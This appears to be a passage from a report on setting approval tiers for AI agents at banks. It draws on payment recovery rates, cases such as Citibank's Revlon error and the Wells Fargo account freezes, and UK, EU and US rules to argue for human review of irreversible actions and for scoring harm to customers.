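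UK Finance reports that victims lost £576.4 million in 2025 and got £354.3 million back. The amount returned combines refunds from victims' banks with money recovered from the accounts that received the payments, and the report doesn't separate the two. Each percentage it gives for money returned is therefore an upper limit on the percentage recovered from those accounts.

That ceiling is most informative where banks rarely have to refund the victim. The refund rules cover only individuals, very small businesses and charities, so they exclude many of the organisations behind the 46% figure. CEO scams mostly affect businesses, and their return rate stayed between 19% and 27% from 2021 to 2025. There were only 197 cases in 2025, worth £5.6 million, so one large recovery could change that year's rate. Invoice scams, in which a thief pretends to be a supplier and claims that its bank details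 have changed, are closer to what might happen to an agent that pays suppliers. Thieves took £28 million from business accounts this way in 2025, of which £10.6 million (38%) was returned. Therefore, r is likely to be well below one half for a payment to a thief's account.

The FBI's figure is much higher because it starts with cases that victims reported quickly. Its Recovery Asset Team contacts banks to freeze stolen money before thieves can move it. In 2024 the team acted on 3,020 complaints involving $848 million, and banks froze $562 million, or 66%, according to the FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for that year. The frozen money still has to be returned to victims. It was about 3% of the $16.6 billion in internet crime losses that Americans reported that year, although many of those losses did not involve a bank transfer that the team could have stopped. The 66% is best read as an estimate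 of what a bank can save when it finds a fraud almost immediately.

Most frauds take longer to find. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) looked at British scam payments from April to December 2023 and found that victims had reported 80% of the value within six months. In a sample of 594 cases from a claims company, many investment scams took 18 months or longer to report. The time needed to discover an agent's error would depend on the kind of error. A nightly check should find a duplicate payment by the next morning, but the bank may not learn that an agent has paid a false invoice until the real supplier asks for its money weeks later.

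These figures are all for fraud. Recovery should be better when the agent mistakenly sends money to an honest person, who is more likely to leave it in the account and agree to return it. The bank can use the fraud figures as a cautious estimate for these errors until it has enough cases of its own.

### When the recipient can keep the money

If the recipient refuses to return the money, the bank can sue. English and American courts generally order people to return money they received by mistake, even if the payer was careless. In England, dishonestly keeping a wrongful credit can also be a crime.

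The recipient has two main defences. One is change of position, which protects someone who spent the money in good faith and would be worse off if they had to repay it. For example, a customer who receives an extra £2,000, believes it is hers and donates it to charity may not have to give it back.

The other defence is that the recipient had a claim to the money. Suppose a customer owes a builder £10,000 and tells the bank to stop the payment because the work is poor. If the agent pays regardless, the builder can argue that the payment settled a real debt. In New York law, this defence is discharge for value, which protects a creditor who receives money towards a debt without having tricked the payer or known about the mistake. If the agent had paid the builder £100,000 by adding a zero, the defence would cover only the £10,000 owed.

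### Citibank's Revlon payment

The best-known test of that defence came from an error by Citibank, which administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 Citibank meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them about $894 million, enough to pay off the entire loan. Nearly all of the money was Citibank's own.

One group of lenders was leaving the loan that day, which Citibank's software could not easily handle. Staff had to enter the transaction as a full repayment and divert the principal to an internal account, so that only the interest would leave the bank. This required entering the internal account in three separate fields, but they entered it in only one.

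A contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three believed that one field was enough. The software showed a warning that money would leave the bank, but without the amount, and staff expected the interest to go out.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders returned their share, but investment managers whose clients had received about $500 million refused. In February 2021 Judge Jesse Furman, of the federal district court in Manhattan, ruled that they could keep it. The payments matched to the cent what Revlon owed, and he found that the lenders had reasonably believed Citibank was paying off the loan on purpose.

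A federal appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. The judges held that a careful lender would have asked Citibank about the payment, because Revlon was in serious financial trouble, its debt was trading far below face value and nobody had given the notice that the loan agreement required before an early repayment. They also held that the defence applies only if the debt is already due, and this loan was not due until 2023. The lenders then returned the money, more than two years after Citibank had sent it.

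Citibank's recoverable share was therefore about 44% after the willing lenders had returned the money, and close to 100%, before legal costs, at the end. A bank that sets r to 1 because the law favors it ignores those two years, when Citibank was missing half a billion dollars and had lost once in court. The outcome could also have been different if the loan had already been due.

The case also shows that adding reviewers may barely raise d, the chance that a reviewer catches an error. The transaction had more human review than most matrices would require, but all three reviewers held the same wrong belief about the software. An approval screen that showed $894 million leaving the bank next to the $7.8 million of interest due would probably have stopped the payment. Ordinary software could also have compared the two amounts and held the payment.

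### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee used a rarely needed backup screen with 15 zeros already in the amount field and didn't delete them. A second employee checked the transaction and missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's balances 90 minutes after the entry was posted, and the bank reversed the credit within hours.

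The credit was about 90,000 times as large as the Revlon payment, yet no money left the bank. Citigroup told the newspaper that other controls would have stopped any of it from going out. But a wrong balance can do harm once somebody relies on it. An agent that read the account an hour after the error might have approved a real payment because the customer appeared to be very rich. The matrix can apply lighter controls to internal entries if the software also blocks outgoing payments from an account after an unusual credit.

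### What the matrix should take from the table

The approval matrix should include the payment system as well as the amount. Many banks let their software choose the system, so an agent may request "a payment of $8,000" before the software has chosen between ACH and FedNow. The software should look up the action tier after it has chosen the system, or else use the tier for the system whose payments are hardest to reverse. If it switches systems because one is down, it has to look up the tier again.

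Each system needs a separate value of r for each type of recipient. A payment to the customer's own account at another bank is fairly safe if the bank has confirmed who owns the account. Payments to a long-standing supplier are usually recoverable because the supplier wants to keep the business, but if the customer owes the supplier money, the supplier may be able to keep the payment under the discharge defence. For new payees, it is safer to base r on the low return rates for business scams.

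The threshold depends heavily on which recovery figure the bank uses. In the earlier break-even example, it was £5,000 with nothing recoverable. Using the 88% reimbursement rate as r would raise it to about £41,700, while using the 20% figure from CEO scams would raise it to £6,250. The 88% describes what customers get back from banks, so using it here would count the bank's own payouts as recovered money and let an agent send nearly seven times as much without review as the 20% figure would.

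If a payment isn't urgent, the bank can have the agent send it in a way that is easier to cancel or reverse. A supplier's invoice due on Friday can go by ACH, or as a future-dated Faster Payment that staff can cancel until the bank submits it. The bank also has to check the agent's payments while it can still recover the money. If it audits ACH payments every two weeks, it will find roughly half of the errors after the five-day reversal period has ended.

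The networks' own limits are too high to control an agent. Each bank can set its own limit below the £1 million maximum, according to Pay.UK's *Transaction limits*. TSB's *Faster Payments*, for example, lists limits of £50,000 per payment and £100,000 per day. FedNow lets banks set thresholds for the value and frequency of payments by customer segment, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *FedNow® Service launches new risk mitigation features and $1 million transaction limit*. A bank can use such limits as a second barrier. If a fault in the software around the agent lets a $2 million payment through, a payment system with a $50,000 limit would still reject it.

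Contract terms agreed in advance can improve recovery. After the first Revlon ruling, many loan agreements began to include clauses that require lenders to return mistaken payments. A bank could ask its own suppliers to accept a similar clause and use a higher r for those that agree. The clause wouldn't bind a thief who received the payment, so the higher value should apply only when the payment goes to account details that the bank has already verified for that supplier.

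## Non-monetary actions that are hard to undo

Recovery rates measure the share of an amount that can be recovered, so they only help with actions that move money. An agent can also close an account or report a customer to a fraud database, and neither instruction contains an amount. If the software treats a missing amount as zero, closing an account falls below every money threshold in the matrix and the agent can do it alone.

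These actions therefore need their own rows. The bank can reverse most entries in its own systems within minutes, but it has much less control over what a landlord, another lender or the police have done in the meantime.

| Action | What the bank can undo | What it can't undo | How long the effect can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing an account | The freeze | Payments that failed meanwhile | Days, or years if a missed payment reaches a credit record |
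| Closing an account | Sometimes the closure | Missed wages and bills | Weeks or months |
| Declining or cutting credit | The decision or the limit | A purchase that fell through | Usually months |
| Reporting a default | The entry | Loans that other lenders refused | Six years in the UK, seven in the US |
| Placing a fraud marker | The entry | Accounts and mortgages that other firms refused | Up to six years |
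| Filing a suspicious-activity report | Errors in it, by sending a correction | What the authorities have read and done | Years |
| Sending data or a letter to the wrong person | Access to a link, if nobody has opened it | What the recipient has read | Indefinitely |
| Making a promise | The offer, until the customer relies on it | What the customer did because of it | Until the bank keeps it or pays |
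| Deleting records | The deletion, if a backup exists | Anything added since the backup | Permanently |

### A freeze on the day rent is due

On a Tuesday evening, an AI agent mistakes a customer's bonus for stolen money and freezes her account. Her £850 rent and £210 car loan payment are due on Wednesday, while the account is still frozen. On Thursday morning, a clerk sees the mistake and lifts the freeze with one click. The log records a freeze of about 36 hours and no movement of money.

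By then both payments have failed. The landlord has recorded her as in arrears, and the car lender may report a missed payment that other lenders can see for six years. Lifting the freeze fixes neither problem. An undo step would also need to list the failed payments, offer to send them again, cover any charges and give the customer a letter for the car lender. A bank that scores a freeze as "fully reversible" because one click lifts it is considering only the change in its own system.

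When a thief is in the account, making the agent wait for approval can be worse than letting it act immediately. If the thief sends £1,000 every five minutes and a reviewer takes half an hour to reach the alert, £6,000 has gone. The bank has little chance of recovering money sent by instant payment.

The choice depends on how many alerts are genuine. Suppose one in ten is genuine, a wrongful half-hour freeze costs the customer £20 on average, and a wrongful two-week freeze costs £1,000. Assume also that the reviewer always decides correctly.

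- Waiting half an hour for approval costs 0.1 × £6,000 = £600 per alert.
- Freezing at once, with a review half an hour later, costs 0.9 × £20 = £18.
- Freezing at once and leaving the account frozen for two weeks costs 0.9 × £1,000 = £900.

On these figures, freezing first is cheaper than waiting even if only one alert in 300 is genuine, provided someone reviews the freeze quickly. The two-week freeze is cheaper than waiting only if at least one alert in seven is genuine. The agent should therefore be able to start a freeze alone, but a person should have to confirm it by a deadline. If nobody does, the software should pass the case to someone more senior, because a thief who waits can get back in if the freeze lapses.

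Instead of freezing the account, the agent could also block only payments to new payees, which would still allow rent payments to a landlord the customer has paid for two years. Since October 2024, UK rules have also allowed a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud to delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the normal deadline. The bank must tell the customer about the delay, unless that would be unlawful, and is liable for any resulting interest and charges.

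### Automated freezes at American banks

The *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, covers account freezes from 2011 to October 2016 that were broad and slow to end. An automated system flagged accounts with suspect deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts too. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the money.

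Wells Fargo agreed to pay over $160 million to more than a million affected customers, or roughly $160 each. Some of the deposits were presumably fraudulent, so not every case was a false alarm. The regulator objected that the bank could often have held only the suspect deposit. The order required the bank to do that, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, where it was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

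The CFPB's order describes a process that included employees, much like the "hold" tier of an approval matrix, although the agency's press statement blamed a "faulty automated filter". Human review did not help customers much, because the standard response to a suspect deposit was still a full freeze.

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against Bank of America, which ran prepaid cards for unemployment benefits, found that the bank froze accounts and rejected customers' fraud claims solely because of a fraud filter's results. Customers had little recourse when there was no fraud, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*. The order prohibited the bank from freezing accounts on the filter's result alone, as the consultancy Klaros pointed out. It applies only to Bank of America, but it is a warning to any American bank that wants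 an agent to freeze accounts without prompt review.

In December 2023 the CFPB alleged that a Minneapolis bank had frozen the benefit cards of tens of thousands of people after widening its criteria for freezes during the pandemic (JD Supra's *CFPB Orders National Bank to Pay Nearly $21 Million For Alleged Misconduct*). A small edit to an AI agent's instructions could also widen its criteria. A bank should test such an edit on past cases and count how many more customers would have had their accounts frozen.

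### Closing an account

British law now gives many customers longer to prepare for a closure. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) require at least 90 days' notice for open-ended contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, while the minimum for older contracts is still two months. The Treasury considered two months too short because people and businesses may struggle to find another provider in time, according to its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025).

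For the newer contracts, the notice must also explain how to complain and give reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision. A language model can easily write a convincing reason that isn't the bank's actual one, so the software should take the reason from the case record and use the model only to put it in plain words.

The 90-day notice period also gives staff time to withdraw a notice that an agent sent by mistake. But the bank doesn't have to give notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account in connection with a serious crime, or when it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering rules require. A fraud agent would mostly propose these kinds of closures, where a mistake takes effect at once. The matrix should have one row for closures with notice and a stricter one for closures without.

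Published figures allow only a wide estimate of how many account closures are wrongful. O'Donnell (2026), in *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, reports that British banks closed 453,230 accounts in 2025, mostly citing financial crime, up from 408,000 in the 2023–24 tax year. Kubiak (2024), in *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*, reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, received 3,858 complaints about frozen or closed accounts in 2023–24. Of these, 705 involved financial crime concerns or politically exposed people, almost three times as many as in 2020–21. The Treasury Committee of the UK Parliament reported that the ombudsman found for the customer in 36% of cases in 2023–24, up from 27% or less in each of the previous three years.

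If that rate applied to all 3,858 complaints, the ombudsman would have upheld about 1,400, or 0.3% of the year's closures. The true error rate is almost certainly higher than 0.3%, because most people never take a complaint to the ombudsman. It is probably much lower than 36%, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The ombudsman can also uphold a complaint because the bank handled a justified closure badly. A bank would need to audit its own closures to get a usable figure.

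Lipson, in *Locked out*, an investigation for the consumer magazine Which?, found that customers who win a complaint about an account closure typically receive compensation and an apology, but the account stays closed. In practice, then, a bank can often only compensate the customer for a closure, even if its software can reopen accounts.

### Credit decisions and credit records

American lenders must explain a refusal of credit, but they can do so afterwards. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision, and 30 days after taking adverse action on an existing account to notify the customer. Adverse action usually includes cutting the limit of a customer who is up to date with payments. The notice must give the specific reasons or say that the customer can ask for them. If an agent cuts a customer's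 limit, she may first learn about it when a hotel declines her card, and she may lose the room even if the bank then restores the limit immediately.

Reporting a default does lasting harm because every lender that checks the record can see it for six years in the UK. In the US, most negative entries stay on the record for seven years. The credit bureau Experian keeps UK account performance data for 11 years, according to Experian's *Data retention*, though lenders normally see only the first six.

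Correcting a wrong entry on a credit report depends on the customer noticing it. In the US, a credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 in some cases, and the bank that supplied the entry must also investigate. In the UK, a bank normally has a month to answer a request to correct personal data. Neither process restores a mortgage offer that expired during the dispute.

Mistaken defaults are easier to prevent than mistaken freezes, because reporting a default isn't urgent. UK lenders are expected to warn customers at least 28 days before they register one. Banks also typically send account data to the bureaus in monthly files, so an agent's mistake can stay in the bank's own system for days before anyone outside sees it. Software can compare the number of new defaults with the previous month's and hold the file if the number has jumped. That would catch an agent that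 had misread a repayment rule for thousands of customers, but it would miss an isolated error.

### Fraud markers

A fraud marker is an entry in a shared database that warns other firms about a customer. The largest British database belongs to Cifas, whose members recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025 (Cifas, *Fraudscape 2026*, 2026). A marker against a suspected fraudster can stay for six years from the date the bank reports it (Financial Ombudsman Service, *DRN-6094969*). Lipson reported that the bank didn't have to tell the customer about the marker, so people might not discover it until other firms had turned them down.

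The amount involved can be small. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6164429*, an 18-year-old opened an account with the bank Zopa to sell tickets. The next day he received £140. The sender disputed the payment almost immediately, but the 18-year-old had already spent the money. Zopa closed the account and placed a marker. An investigator at the ombudsman initially thought the case might be a buyer-seller dispute. A money threshold of £150 would have let an agent close the account and place the marker alone.

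Transaction data alone will rarely justify a fraud marker. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Fraud markers*, a bank needs clear, relevant and rigorous evidence, including its reasons for thinking the customer took part in the fraud and wasn't an innocent party. The ombudsman also expects recordings of any calls in which the bank questioned the customer. An agent can collect the statements and login records, but a person should hear the customer's explanation and decide whether to apply the marker.

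Lipson reported that the ombudsman received at least 1,155 complaints that mentioned Cifas in 2022–23 and was upholding 31% of such complaints. In a later case, *DRN-5946650* (Rippengale, 2025), an ombudsman ordered Santander to remove a marker that had made a customer's remortgage difficult and to pay him £200. Some banks find their own mistakes. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5574264*, Cynergy admitted placing a marker in error and said it had removed the marker two months after recording it.

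Removing a customer's marker from one database may leave an entry in another. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827642* concerns a man who was about 18 when Santander reported him in 2020. Cifas later removed his marker early, but an entry in a second database, National Hunter, remained, and he still had trouble opening accounts. The ombudsman found that Santander had treated him fairly, so the marker was not wrongful, but a bank that does place one wrongly has to know every database it reported to. The agent's log should therefore record each of them.

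### Suspicious-activity reports

A bank files a suspicious-activity report to tell the authorities that it suspects money laundering or another crime. US law forbids the bank from telling anyone involved in the transaction about the report, and in the UK "tipping off" a customer can be a crime, so the customer can't help the bank find a mistake. US banks generally have 30 days from first detecting the activity to file, or 60 if they can't identify a suspect. British banks have to report as soon as practicable.

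A customer service agent should therefore have no access to these reports. If it can read one, a persistent customer may get it to reveal why his payment is late. The bank should also give the agent a neutral standard reply for such cases, since an agent that has to make up an excuse may hint at the real reason.

In the UK, a bank can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before it carries out a suspicious transaction. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it refuses, the bank generally has to wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that. A mistaken report can therefore leave a customer without her money for weeks and without an explanation. British banks also have to appoint an officer who decides whether to report staff suspicions. An agent can draft the report for that officer, but it shouldn't file the report itself.

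### Letters, promises and deleted records

If an agent emails a statement to the wrong person, the bank can't undo the disclosure. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, the bank has 72 hours after becoming aware of a data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the people affected without undue delay. If a customer has fled a violent partner and the bank sends him a letter that reveals her new address, she can be in danger as soon as he opens it.

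A short delay does little harm here, so the software can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and check each address against the customer record. It should also compare the account number in the attachment with the recipient's. Letters usually wait for a daily print run, which gives the bank a few hours for the same checks.

A message can also commit the bank's money if it makes a promise. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A bank's agent could similarly tell a customer that the bank will waive a £900 early repayment charge, and she might repay her mortgage because of it. That promise should be in the same tier as a £900 refund. The bank could enforce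 this by letting the agent confirm a waiver only after it appears in the ledger.

Deleted records can be irreplaceable, and the bank may need them to reverse the agent's other mistakes. Anti-money-laundering rules in the UK and US also require banks to keep many customer records for five years. A bank can make mistaken deletions nearly harmless by giving agents a command that only hides a record. Separate software can then erase the record weeks later if the law allows.

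### The law on automated decisions

Some of these actions need a person for legal reasons, regardless of their tier in the matrix. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of refusing an online credit application. A two-week freeze on someone's wages would very likely count, while a ten-minute hold on one payment probably wouldn't.

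A bank can still automate such a decision if a contract with the customer makes it necessary, if the law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the bank relies on a contract or consent, the customer can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, so a bank that wants its agent to freeze accounts needs to check what each country's law permits.

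An approval step doesn't automatically take the bank outside Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates scores for lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

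The case concerned a score that one company sold to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when the same bank runs the agent and employs the reviewer. But the reasoning would also apply there. If staff approve 99% of an agent's proposed credit refusals within a few seconds, a court could well find that the agent made the decisions. European data protection regulators also say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

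The UK has loosened its version of these rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed banks to let software make significant decisions alone. The bank must tell the customer about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health information, which an agent reading account transactions could easily pick up from payments to a clinic, for example. For other data, a British bank can let an agent cut a credit limit and have a person review it on request, whereas an EU bank first needs one of the three exceptions.

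The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. Banks that use these systems will have to keep their logs for at least six months, assess how they affect people's fundamental rights and assign trained people to oversee them. Customers will be able to ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. An amending law moved the start date for these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

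The credit category excludes AI that detects financial fraud. The high-risk duties will therefore apply to an agent that assesses a customer and declines her £500 overdraft, but generally not to one that freezes her wages over suspected fraud. Article 22 may still apply to the freeze.

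## Customer harm and vulnerability as scoring factors

The customer impact score counts only the harm to the customer, not the bank's loss, because a mistake can affect the two very differently. An AI agent that wrongly cancels a customer's overdraft loses the bank almost nothing but may leave her with no money for food. If the agent instead refunds her £2,000 too much, the bank loses money and she gains it.

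### The parts of customer impact

Customer impact has five parts. Software can check something about each of them, but it can also miss a lot.

| Part | What it measures | What software can check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | The amount compared with what the customer has | Balances at this bank | Savings and debts elsewhere |
| Lost access | Payments or borrowing the customer can no longer make | Scheduled payments and overdraft use | Rent she pays in cash |
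| Distress | Fear, worry and embarrassment | Complaints and repeated calls | Customers who stay silent |
| Time to put right | How long until she is back where she was | How long past corrections took | Her dealings with a landlord or lender afterwards |
| Number affected | How many customers the same error reaches | Accounts under the same rule | Family members who rely on the account |

A bank should score an action by its most serious factor, because an average can hide serious harm. A wrongly blocked card scores low on money lost and time to put right, but a customer who has just filled up at a petrol station may have no other way to pay.

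Distress is the hardest part to score, but the Financial Ombudsman Service's compensation bands offer a rough scale. The ombudsman typically awards up to £300 for a mistake that takes reasonable effort to sort out, and up to about £750 for considerable distress or disruption.

The total amount taken is a poor guide to harm when an error affects many people. An agent could wrongly take £300,000 by taking £1 from each of 300,000 customers or £300 from each of 1,000. The first error would barely hurt anyone. In the FCA's Financial Lives 2024 survey, 10% of UK adults had no cash savings and another 21% had less than £1,000. If the bank's customers are typical, about 310 of the 1,000 people who lost £300 would have little or nothing to fall back on.

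### The same £300 error for two customers

Suppose an agent collects a £300 loan repayment twice from each of two customers on a Tuesday, and the bank returns the extra £300 to each of them on Friday. Before the second collection, one customer had £20,000 in her account and the other had £350. Both have £340 rent due on Wednesday and no wages until the following week.

| | Customer with £20,000 | Customer with £350 |
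|---|---|---|
| Share of balance taken | 1.5% | 86% |
| Money left | £19,700 | £50 |
| Rent on Wednesday | Paid | Fails, £290 short |
| Likely distress | Annoyance | Fear of arrears, and little money for food |
| Time to put right | Until Friday | Until Friday for the £300, longer for the missed rent |

At 4% interest, the first customer loses about 10p. The bank loses almost nothing in either case and can reverse both collections with a ledger entry. A matrix that scored only the money at stake and reversibility would put both collections in the same tier.

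The bank can measure the difference as a shortfall:

shortfall = payments due before the bank corrects the error + amount of the error − money available

A negative result counts as zero. The shortfall is zero for the first customer and 340 + 300 − 350 = £290 for the second. If the bank found the error on Tuesday evening, before the rent was due, neither customer would have a shortfall, so faster checks reduce customer harm as well as the bank's losses.

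Whether a customer can still make upcoming payments is a better measure of harm than the share of the balance lost. A customer with £5,000 who has to pay a £4,900 house deposit tomorrow would lose only 6% of her balance to a £300 error, but she would be £200 short of the deposit.

The software can calculate the shortfall before it sends the agent's call, and hold the call if the shortfall is above zero. A clerk reviewing the held collection would probably notice that the customer had already paid. However, the bank's records may be incomplete. A customer with £350 may have savings elsewhere, and one who pays her rent by hand may have no scheduled payment for the software to find. The software can identify some unscheduled payments like this from regular monthly payments to the same payee.

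### Conduct rules on customer harm

British banks have had to follow the Consumer Duty, the FCA's rules on outcomes for retail customers, since July 2023. Its three cross-cutting rules require firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*, 2026). Whether harm is foreseeable depends on what the bank knew or should reasonably have known, and the Duty doesn't require a bank to prevent every harm. For example, a bank that takes £300 from an account holding £350 can foresee that the next day's rent payment will fail, because it can see the balance and the scheduled payment.

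The FCA's 2021 guidance on vulnerable customers adds that some people are especially likely to be harmed because of their health, life events, low resilience or low capability. The FCA reviewed how firms treated these customers and decided in March 2025 to leave the guidance unchanged. In July 2026 it published another review, on how firms monitor outcomes under the Duty. Smaller firms can use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026).

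The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October 2026, describes good and poor practice in using AI. It covers tools that banks buy from suppliers as well as those they build, and includes 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA publication contains no new rules. The regulator expects firms to apply existing rules to AI and to test outcomes for customers with different characteristics, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports.

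American law bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh that injury. A small harm to many people can count as substantial, so the £1 error above could qualify. The CFPB used this test against Wells Fargo's account freezes. The test doesn't require a bank to identify vulnerable customers.

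Singapore relies on MAS's fair dealing guidelines, which since 2024 have covered all financial institutions and their products. Under MAS's 2018 AI principles, firms should also justify using personal attributes, which would include a vulnerability flag, in automated decisions. In Australia, licensed firms must provide financial services "efficiently, honestly and fairly", and banks that follow the industry's code of practice promise to take extra care with vulnerable customers.

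### The Mills Review on agents and harm

In *The Mills Review*, commissioned by the FCA's Board, Mills (2026) expects firms to sort agents' actions by risk, automating more of the routine, easily reversed tasks and applying stronger controls to actions that are high in value or material to a customer's outcome. These criteria closely match the three measures in an approval matrix. However, this is a forecast of what firms will do, and Mills doesn't specify amounts or tiers.

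Mills describes five roles for people, ranging from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who sets an agent's limits and monitors the results. He concludes that the Consumer Duty works well while people make the decisions, but becomes harder to apply once AI prepares actions for approval, and harder still once people only observe. He warns that when AI makes thousands of small decisions over time, "detriment may occur before consumers are aware". As more firms use agents, a problem may also spread to several firms and many customers before anyone detects it.

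One of Mills's examples of the observer role is customer service in which AI resolves requests from start to finish while staff review quality and complaints. A bank that uses complaints to find its agent's mistakes has a serious problem, because customers can't complain about an error they haven't noticed, and some of those it hurts most may not be able to reach the bank. Mills cites Financial Lives data in which 45% of adults with low financial capability agreed that there were suitable ways to contact a provider when they needed to, compared with 65% of all adults. Staff therefore also have to check a sample of the agent's actions, including some that nobody complained about.

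The FCA's Board and executives decide what to do with Mills's seven recommendations. The FCA is building six of them into its current work, with more emphasis on testing and monitoring than on further consultation, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). British banks probably shouldn't wait for a rule on approval tiers.

### From a conduct rule to an action tier

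None of these texts sets an approval tier or an amount above which a person must approve an agent's action. A bank has to infer its tiers from more general duties.

Suppose an agent proposes cutting a customer's overdraft limit from £500 to £100. She loses little if she never uses the overdraft, but if she is £420 overdrawn before every payday, her payments will start to fail. The bank can foresee this from her account history, so it has to act to prevent it.

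The Consumer Duty lets the bank choose the method. The bank could warn the customer well in advance, have a person approve the cut, or program the software to reject any limit below the most she has recently borrowed. The software rule would probably protect her better than a reviewer who approves forty cuts an hour. Mills also warns that oversight can weaken when reviewers are overloaded.

A person is more useful when the important facts aren't in the bank's records. A customer who has just lost her job may never have used her overdraft but may soon need it. A reasonable matrix might therefore let the agent cut overdraft limits unused for a year, if the customer gets notice and can object. It would hold cuts for customers who use their overdrafts, and the software would reject any cut below the amount in use.

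Another bank could read the same rules and hold every limit cut. Both banks could defend their choice if they had recorded whom the action could harm, how they expected to prevent that harm and what happened afterwards. A bank that applied its money thresholds to limit cuts would have a much weaker defence, because a limit cut moves no money.

### How many customers are vulnerable

Financial Lives 2024 found that 49% of UK adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability. If a bank held every action that affected a vulnerable customer, staff would have to review about half of the agent's work.

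Vulnerability is too broad a category to use as a score. A customer with poor hearing may need a different way to contact the bank, but a wrong £300 charge may hurt him no more than anyone else. The same charge could make a customer with no savings miss her rent. The score should therefore use only characteristics that make the proposed action more harmful. Poor hearing would count, for example, if the agent proposed to confirm an account closure by phone.

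Many customers never tell their bank that they are vulnerable. Each bank can estimate how many it is missing by comparing the share of customers it has flagged with the survey figure. If a bank has flagged 4% of its customers and they resemble the wider population, it has identified at most one in twelve of those with a characteristic of vulnerability. Treating everyone without a flag as resilient would misclassify the rest.

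### A stored flag, a signal or a cautious default

A bank can account for vulnerability by storing a flag on the customer's record, looking for signals in each conversation, or setting a cautious tier for everyone.

Staff usually add a vulnerability flag to a customer's record after the customer tells them about a problem. The software can check the flag before any action, including a nightly review of credit limits in which the agent never talks to the customer. But flags miss most vulnerable people and go out of date. A flag added for a bereavement in 2019 may be a poor guide to the customer's situation now.

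Signals in a conversation, such as a customer mentioning that he lost his job or asking the same question three times, can identify vulnerable people who have never told the bank they need help. In one of the FCA's examples of good practice, a firm kept a live list of vulnerability signals that its chatbot used to flag customers who might need help from human advisers, The Paypers reported. These signals don't help with actions that happen without a conversation, and software can misread them.

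Under a cautious default, the bank assumes that any customer could be badly harmed. This needs no personal data and protects people who don't tell the bank about their problems. The cost of review depends on how common the action is. The servicing agent proposes 40 account closures and 960 small refunds a day, so at £4 per review, checking them all would cost £160 a day for the closures and £3,840 for the refunds.

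A cautious default therefore suits rare, harmful actions such as closures. For common actions that take money from customers, the shortfall check is better than a default or a flag because it is based on the state of the account that day and doesn't require the bank to label anyone. Flags and signals can then add protection in the remaining cases, such as when illness makes it hard for a customer to deal with a letter.

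### Testing the vulnerability input

The FCA warns against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerable customers without testing and safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of how well a model identifies these customers.

Suppose that in 100 of 1,000 conversations, the customer is in circumstances that would make an error especially harmful. A model flags 70 of these customers and 90 of the other 900. It is right in 88% of conversations. A model that never flagged anyone would be right in 90% but would miss all 100 of these customers. The bank should therefore track the 30 customers the model missed and the 56% of its flags that were wrong, rather than its overall accuracy. To find missed customers, trained staff have to read a random sample of the conversations the model didn't flag.

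Paired tests can show how the agent uses information about a customer's vulnerability. The bank sends the agent the same refund request twice, adding "my husband died last month" to one version. The refund should be the same in both, though the agent might also offer the bereaved customer a chance to speak to someone. If the agent pays her less or tries to sell her a product, the bank has found a fault before it affects a real customer.

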